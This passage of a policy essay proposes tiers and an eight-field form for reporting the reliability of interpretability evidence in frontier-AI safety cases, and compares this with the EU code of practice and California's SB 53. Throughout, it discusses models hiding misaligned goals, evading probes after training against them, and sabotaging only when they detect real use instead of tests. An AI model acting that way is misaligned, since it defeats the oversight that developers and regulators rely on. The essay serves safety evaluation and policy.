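| Exploratory | Suggests a hypothesis or a further test | A label saying that nobody has estimated the error |
| Supporting | Strengthens a conclusion that would stand without it | All eight fields, with "unknown" where necessary; a judged bound is acceptable |
| Load-bearing | The conclusion would fail without it | All eight fields complete, an estimated or certified bound with an interval, and replication by an outside team |

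A reviewer can find the right tier by crossing out the claim and asking whether the developer would still have grounds to release the model. This follows the principle behind ASME's V&V 40 that more rigour is needed when a decision relies more heavily on a simulation.

Safety integrity levels, which Feakins and colleagues suggest adapting for frontier AI, are a similar precedent from engineering. A risk assessment determines which level a protective system must reach. In IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, the lowest of the four levels allows a rarely used protective system to fail up to one time in ten when it is needed, and the highest allows less than one failure in 10,000. An audit team that found the flaw in all 29 test models would just about have shown that it meets the lowest level, and only for planted flaws. Feakins and colleagues mention engineers' long-standing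 reservations about these levels and expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI. They also note that both fields accept qualitative arguments. The two lower tiers allow such arguments.

Developers would be tempted to call every claim "supporting". A reviewer can check that label by looking at what else supports the same conclusion. In Anthropic's February report, the interpretability investigation is one of seven lines of evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't have hidden misaligned goals from the assessment. The others include the model's unreliability on complex tasks and the audits of test models. Six would remain without the investigation, so "supporting" is the right tier unless those six share its blind spots.

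For a claim that the safety case depends on, the outside team would need a written procedure, access to the model's activations, and a set of test models, including some without flaws. It would repeat the search without knowing which models have flaws. This could take a lot of researchers' time. If the "several person-weeks" that Anthropic's researchers spent on Opus 4.6 were four, repeating the search on 29 test models would take 116 person-weeks. Four or five researchers would have to work on it full time to finish within six months, the longest gap that Anthropic expects between risk reports.

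That much work may be reasonable for a claim that the release of a very capable model depends on, but not for a supporting claim. AI agents could do part of the work, as they did in the original investigation. A developer who can't wait that long could also restrict what the model may do, so that the safety case no longer depends on the claim.

These demands go beyond normal practice even in ordinary AI testing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Its own survey of 373 studies is mainly about another problem, Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

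Requiring a certain detection rate could lead developers to target the number itself. They could plant flaws that are easy to find, or try ten versions of a probe and report the one that happened to score best. Most dangerously, they could train the model until the probe stops raising alarms, which might teach the model to misbehave in ways the probe doesn't detect.

Outsiders can prevent the first two by choosing the flaws after the developer has finalized the tool. To address the third, the developer should say under "validation cases" whether training used the tool in any way. Anthropic already makes a similar statement about two sabotage tests, saying that it designed no part of Opus 4.6's training to raise or lower the model's performance on them. Ulurmak and Kurban also recommend reporting capability, behavioural robustness and disclosure separately instead of merging them into one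 safety score. Nobody should merge the eight fields into a grade either, because a developer could then make up for weak validation with a large sample.

### The February claim in this format

In February, Anthropic thought it "likely, though not certain" that its investigation of Opus 4.6 would have caught certain misaligned goals. With the information in the risk report, the form would look like this:

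| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | If Opus 4.6 had a coherent misaligned goal that was active in a broad variety of contexts, the investigation would have caught it |
| Tier | Supporting |
| Quantity of interest | The investigation's detection rate for such goals |
| Inputs and model version covered | Claude Opus 4.6; contexts: (blank) |
| Discrepancy, and how the developer measured it | (blank) |
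| Type of bound | Judged |
| Sample and interval | Several person-weeks of work; number of contexts: (blank); interval: (blank) |
| Validation cases, and their distance from real use | For this investigation: (blank). Closest case: one Haiku 3.5 model with a planted objective, which human teams audited using some of the same methods |
| Known misses | Specific cases: (blank). Unlikely to catch misalignment that was inactive in the contexts studied |
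| Result that would have counted against the claim | (blank) |

The statement is about a detection rate, but Anthropic had not measured one for this procedure, so the word "likely" expresses the researchers' judgement. The form shows a reviewer that there is little to check, but it doesn't expose an error, because Anthropic presents the statement as a judgement.

Anthropic could probably fill in several of the blanks without new experiments. The researchers must have some record of which contexts they looked at, and they could say what they would have treated as a sign of a misaligned goal. The risk report refers readers to the model's system card for the key findings, but readers also need a count of the places where the researchers looked and found nothing.

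Researchers can specify some warning signs before an open-ended search, though not all of them. For example, the researchers could have agreed beforehand to report any feature that was active across unrelated tasks and whose removal made the model follow its instructions more closely.

To fill in the discrepancy, someone would first have to run the same investigation on test models. The Haiku 3.5 model is a useful precedent in one respect, because Anthropic says it was the only one of its major exercises in which researchers made extensive efforts to make the flaw hard to discover. Even with such tests, a developer would have to write "unknown" for goals that arose naturally.

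### Other ways to evaluate and report findings

The most detailed alternative is the framework of Barez and colleagues, who propose evaluating interpretability findings on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the components' real effects? | Average gap between the predicted and measured effects of changing a component |
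| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Highest result minus lowest, divided by the average |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Share of performance lost without them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

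Barez and colleagues want researchers to report all five measures, together with failures and comparisons with simple baselines such as random directions, to counter a habit of reporting carefully selected examples. For a claim about a circuit or a feature, their measures are more specific than the eight fields, and a developer could use them to fill in the discrepancy.

Some of these measures depend on choices that a developer would have to disclose. To measure specificity, researchers divide a component's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. Suppose removing a feature changes a refusal score by 2.0 and three control scores by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The specificity is 2.0/3.0, or 67%. If the researchers add ten more controls that each change by 0.2, it falls to 2.0/5.0, or 40%, although the feature is the same. The stability measure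 also depends on how many settings researchers try, because the gap between the highest and lowest results can widen but never narrow as they add more. A careful team that tries many settings could therefore seem to have a less stable finding than a careless team that tries few.

The framework is less suitable for claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden goal. Most of its measures involve removing or replacing components that researchers have found, so they can't be applied when a search finds nothing. Researchers could still test stability by repeating the search, but a search that missed a hidden goal every time would also be perfectly stable.

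Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that evaluating all five dimensions could require too many resources for large studies. They recommend different priorities for different methods, such as comparing features across random seeds for sparse autoencoders. In a safety case, the priorities also need to depend on the decision the case supports.

Fixed verbal scales take far less work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%, while US intelligence agencies use it for 55% to 80%. Under the IPCC's definition, Anthropic's February statement would mean that the investigation would miss at most about a third of the goals in question, and under the agencies' definition, between 20% and 45%. Either definition would fit on one line of a risk report, and readers would learn more from it than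 from an undefined "likely".

Defining the words only partly solves the problem. Psychologists who tested the IPCC's scale found that readers interpreted the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the range next to the word helped. A scale also doesn't show whether a probability comes from 500 trials or an informal conversation. The IPCC uses separate terms for the strength of the evidence, which serve much the same purpose as stating the type of bound.

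When the only available number is a judgement, structured expert elicitation can make it more trustworthy. Anthropic used an informal version to assess whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Their estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that range may reflect real differences between jobs, but it also makes it unclear whose judgement to trust.

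The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that addresses this question:

1. Each expert gives a low, middle and high value for every quantity, such that the true value should lie between the low and high values 90% of the time.
2. Some of the quantities, often about ten, are test questions to which the organisers will know the answers.
3. The organisers give more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the true answers about as often as they should.

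On ten test questions, a calibrated expert's 90% ranges would miss the true answer once on average. They would miss four or more times only about 1% of the time, so that many misses would be a good reason to discount the expert.

For interpretability, the test questions could come from blind audits. An expert might predict how many of 20 planted flaws a team will find, or how much removing a feature will change a refusal score. Scoring these predictions would give the expert a track record, and no such record supports Anthropic's "likely". But the record would cover only planted flaws, so elicitation is a good way to set a judged bound and can't turn it into an estimated bound.

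### What the EU and California already require

Neither the EU nor California requires developers to put an error bound on interpretability evidence, but the EU comes closer. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply.

The code calls for model evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour". The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part of the code, defines this as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Companies may show internal validity through large enough samples and measurements of statistical significance and power, but they could also choose other methods. Quick evaluations during development don't have to meet the standard, much as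 exploratory findings need only a label in the proposed tiers.

A search for hidden goals would probably count as a model evaluation under the code. The definition covers any technique for assessing a systemic risk, and loss of control is one such risk. Interpretability isn't among the code's examples of evaluation methods, but that list is open-ended.

California's SB 53 is a narrower law. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A California Assembly analysis calls it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, but doesn't require them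 to report how uncertain those results are.

| Proposed element | EU code | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample and interval | Sample size, significance and power, as examples of rigour | No requirement |
| Distance from real use | External validity, for example by documenting how the test differs from the real world | No requirement |
| Known misses | Limitations of the safety measures; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | No requirement |
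| Result that would count against the claim | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold | No requirement |
| Outside replication | Independent external evaluations, with exceptions | A statement of how far third parties were involved |

The code also requires a company deciding whether a risk is acceptable to include a safety margin that accounts for the limits of its assessment. One example it gives is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose earlier audits had missed flaws would therefore have reason to widen the margin, which is close to a requirement for calibration.

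However, the European Commission lets companies express the risk itself in words. One of the code's examples of an acceptable estimate is "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", with no definition of "unlikely". It is hard to see how a regulator could check whether a margin is wide enough when the risk isn't expressed as a number.

The code could make outside replication easier, because it says that evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, including its activations where appropriate, and that at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. That might be enough time to repeat one search, but if each search needed four person-weeks, repeating it on 29 test models in the same period would take 29 people.

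Both sets of rules also let developers withhold confidential details from the public. A list of known misses, for example, could help someone evade a safeguard, and might end up in the training data of a later model. Under the code, the company gives the EU's AI Office its report without redactions, except where national security laws require them, while the public gets a summary. SB 53 lets developers remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

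A developer can likewise write "redacted" in the proposed form where it is withholding an answer and "unknown" where it doesn't have one. It could usually still publish a detection rate and the sample size, because these reveal little about how a tool works.

A harder objection is that numbers could discourage disclosure. "Likely, though not certain" is difficult to prove wrong, but a claimed detection rate of 90% looks bad once an audit has missed two flaws out of five. SB 53 may add to this worry because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. An estimate published with its sample and method would be easier to defend on those grounds than an unexplained one.

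Readers' reactions may deter developers more than the law does, because a company that publishes a form with six blanks can look worse than one that publishes a single confident sentence or nothing. Reviewers could counter this by treating a missing form as entirely blank, but it would be better if all developers used the same form. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, signatories of the EU code already have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently. The taskforce could agree on a common format, or at least on what "unlikely" means.

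### When to give no number

Sometimes developers should report "none" instead of a number, even for an important claim, for example when the claim's central term has no usable definition. The EU code defines deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Reviewers could use this definition to label transcripts, but not to identify which internal feature represents deception, because several features may be active whenever a model misleads someone. If a developer is "95% sure" that one of them is the deception feature, no observation would settle whether the developer was right.

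The developer can still report numbers for a narrower claim, for instance that the feature is active in 90% of the transcripts that reviewers labelled deceptive and in 4% of the others. The developer then has to argue separately that these rates are good enough for the safety case's purpose.

A detection rate would also mislead when there are no known positive cases. Auditors have never had a confirmed natural hidden goal to look for, so their sample size is zero and the data are compatible with any detection rate for such goals from 0% to 100%. It would be a mistake to halve a 90% detection rate on planted flaws to be cautious and report 45% as an estimate, because the discount is a guess and combining it with a measured rate hides that. If a decision requires a number, experts can provide one, as long as the developer labels it as expert judgment and reports the 90% separately.

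If a model may react to being tested, even plenty of test data may not show how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose an agent commits no sabotage in 1,000 independent test sessions. The 95% upper limit on its sabotage rate is 0.3%, but only for sessions like those. If the agent recognises tests and waits for real work, its rate in real use could be much higher. Running 100,000 test sessions with no sabotage would lower the limit to 0.003%, which looks more convincing but is no more relevant to real use. Monitored sessions of real work would be a better basis for a number, provided the agent can't tell which sessions are monitored.

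In February, Anthropic set a useful example by leaving the score for a test called Subversion Strategy out of its risk report. The test examines whether a model can misbehave so rarely that the behaviour never appears in testing but does appear at least once in a larger deployment. The researchers concluded that they had clearly failed to bring out the full ability of Opus 4.6 on this task, and said they had no confidence in the value of the results. A low score would have looked reassuring, but it might only have reflected the problems with the test.

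Leaving out a number doesn't remove the uncertainty from the safety case. If the safety case relies on a claim that depends on a detection rate nobody can estimate, the developer should assume the worst value the evidence allows. For natural hidden goals, that value is zero, so a search that found nothing would provide no reassurance.
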